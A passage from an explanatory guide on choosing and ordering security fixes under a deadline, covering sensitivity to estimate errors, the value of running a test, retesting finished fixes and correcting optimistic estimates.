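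Errors in the time estimates matter even more. If the outbound block took seven weeks instead of six, the staff login would no longer fit into the eight weeks available, and the lowest risk the company could reach in that time would rise from 0.018 to 0.034.

Changing one number at a time can miss errors that occur together. If the staff login and the record permissions both fail half as often as the company thinks, the stolen-login route falls to 0.005, and the outbound block with the input filter becomes the best set. It leaves 0.014, compared with 0.015 for the original choice, so the mistake would add only 0.001. The difference is usually small near the point where the best choice switches. Overlapping failures can also cause errors, and could make the filter fix worthless. A team with more guesses than it can test by hand can run a Monte Carlo simulation and count how often each set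 comes out best.

### When a week of testing beats a week of fixing

Testing takes time away from repairs, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change what the team does. Economists use the term *value of information* for the expected improvement in the decision.

Suppose the company has only four weeks, and believes that the tool review misses either 4% or 20% of malicious tools. It can spend one week finding out by submitting harmless fake add-ons. It has three plans:

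- *Input filter and staff login, no test.* These take all four weeks and remove 0.041, whatever the state of the tool review.
- *Tool review, no test.* This removes 0.015 if the review misses 4%, and 0.075 if it misses 20%.
- *Test first.* If the review misses 20%, the company uses the remaining three weeks to fix it and removes 0.075. If not, it does the input filter and removes 0.025.

If *p* is the chance that the review misses 20%, the test-first plan removes 0.025 + 0.05*p* on average, which is more than 0.041 when *p* is above 32%.

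| Chance that the review misses 20% | Filter and login | Tool review | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 40% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.070 |

The test is most useful between 10% and 90%, when the company doesn't know which repair it needs. At 10%, it isn't worth running, because it will probably confirm what the company already believes. It also hardly helps at 90%, because the company could go straight to the repair.

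The calculation assumes that the test is conclusive, and a test with 50 fake add-ons nearly would be. If the company judges the review to be bad when six or more get through, it will be wrong about 1% of the time if the review's true miss rate is 4%, and about 5% of the time if it is 20%.

With eight weeks available, the same test would be a waste, because no result could change the best set and losing a week would leave too little time to complete that set. The company would learn more by trying an early version of the outbound block on a few dozen attacks, because a miss rate well above 21% would be a reason to change the plan.

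### Retesting after a fix

Testing a finished fix replaces one of the guesses with a measurement. Suppose the engineers complete the outbound block and send 100 test attacks at it. They expected 10 to get through, but 40 do, so the total risk is 0.076 instead of 0.034. With two weeks left, the input filter would remove 0.02 and the staff login 0.016, so the company should change its plan and work on the filter next. The test should include attacks that the engineers did not use while building the fix, or it will make the fix look better than it is.

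Even when estimates are unbiased, the chosen fixes tend to deliver less than estimated, because a team tends to choose the fixes it has overrated. Suppose two fixes would each remove 0.02, but each estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. The team picks the fix with the higher estimate. That estimate is 0.03 in three cases out of four and 0.01 in the fourth, so it averages 0.025, a quarter more than the fix delivers.

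A team can correct its estimates by keeping a record of predicted and measured results. If its fixes usually achieve 60% of what the engineers predict, multiplying every estimate by 0.6 leaves the ranking unchanged, though the team should expect a higher residual risk. The ranking can change if the percentage differs by type of work, for instance if changes to permissions achieve everything the engineers predict and new filters achieve half.
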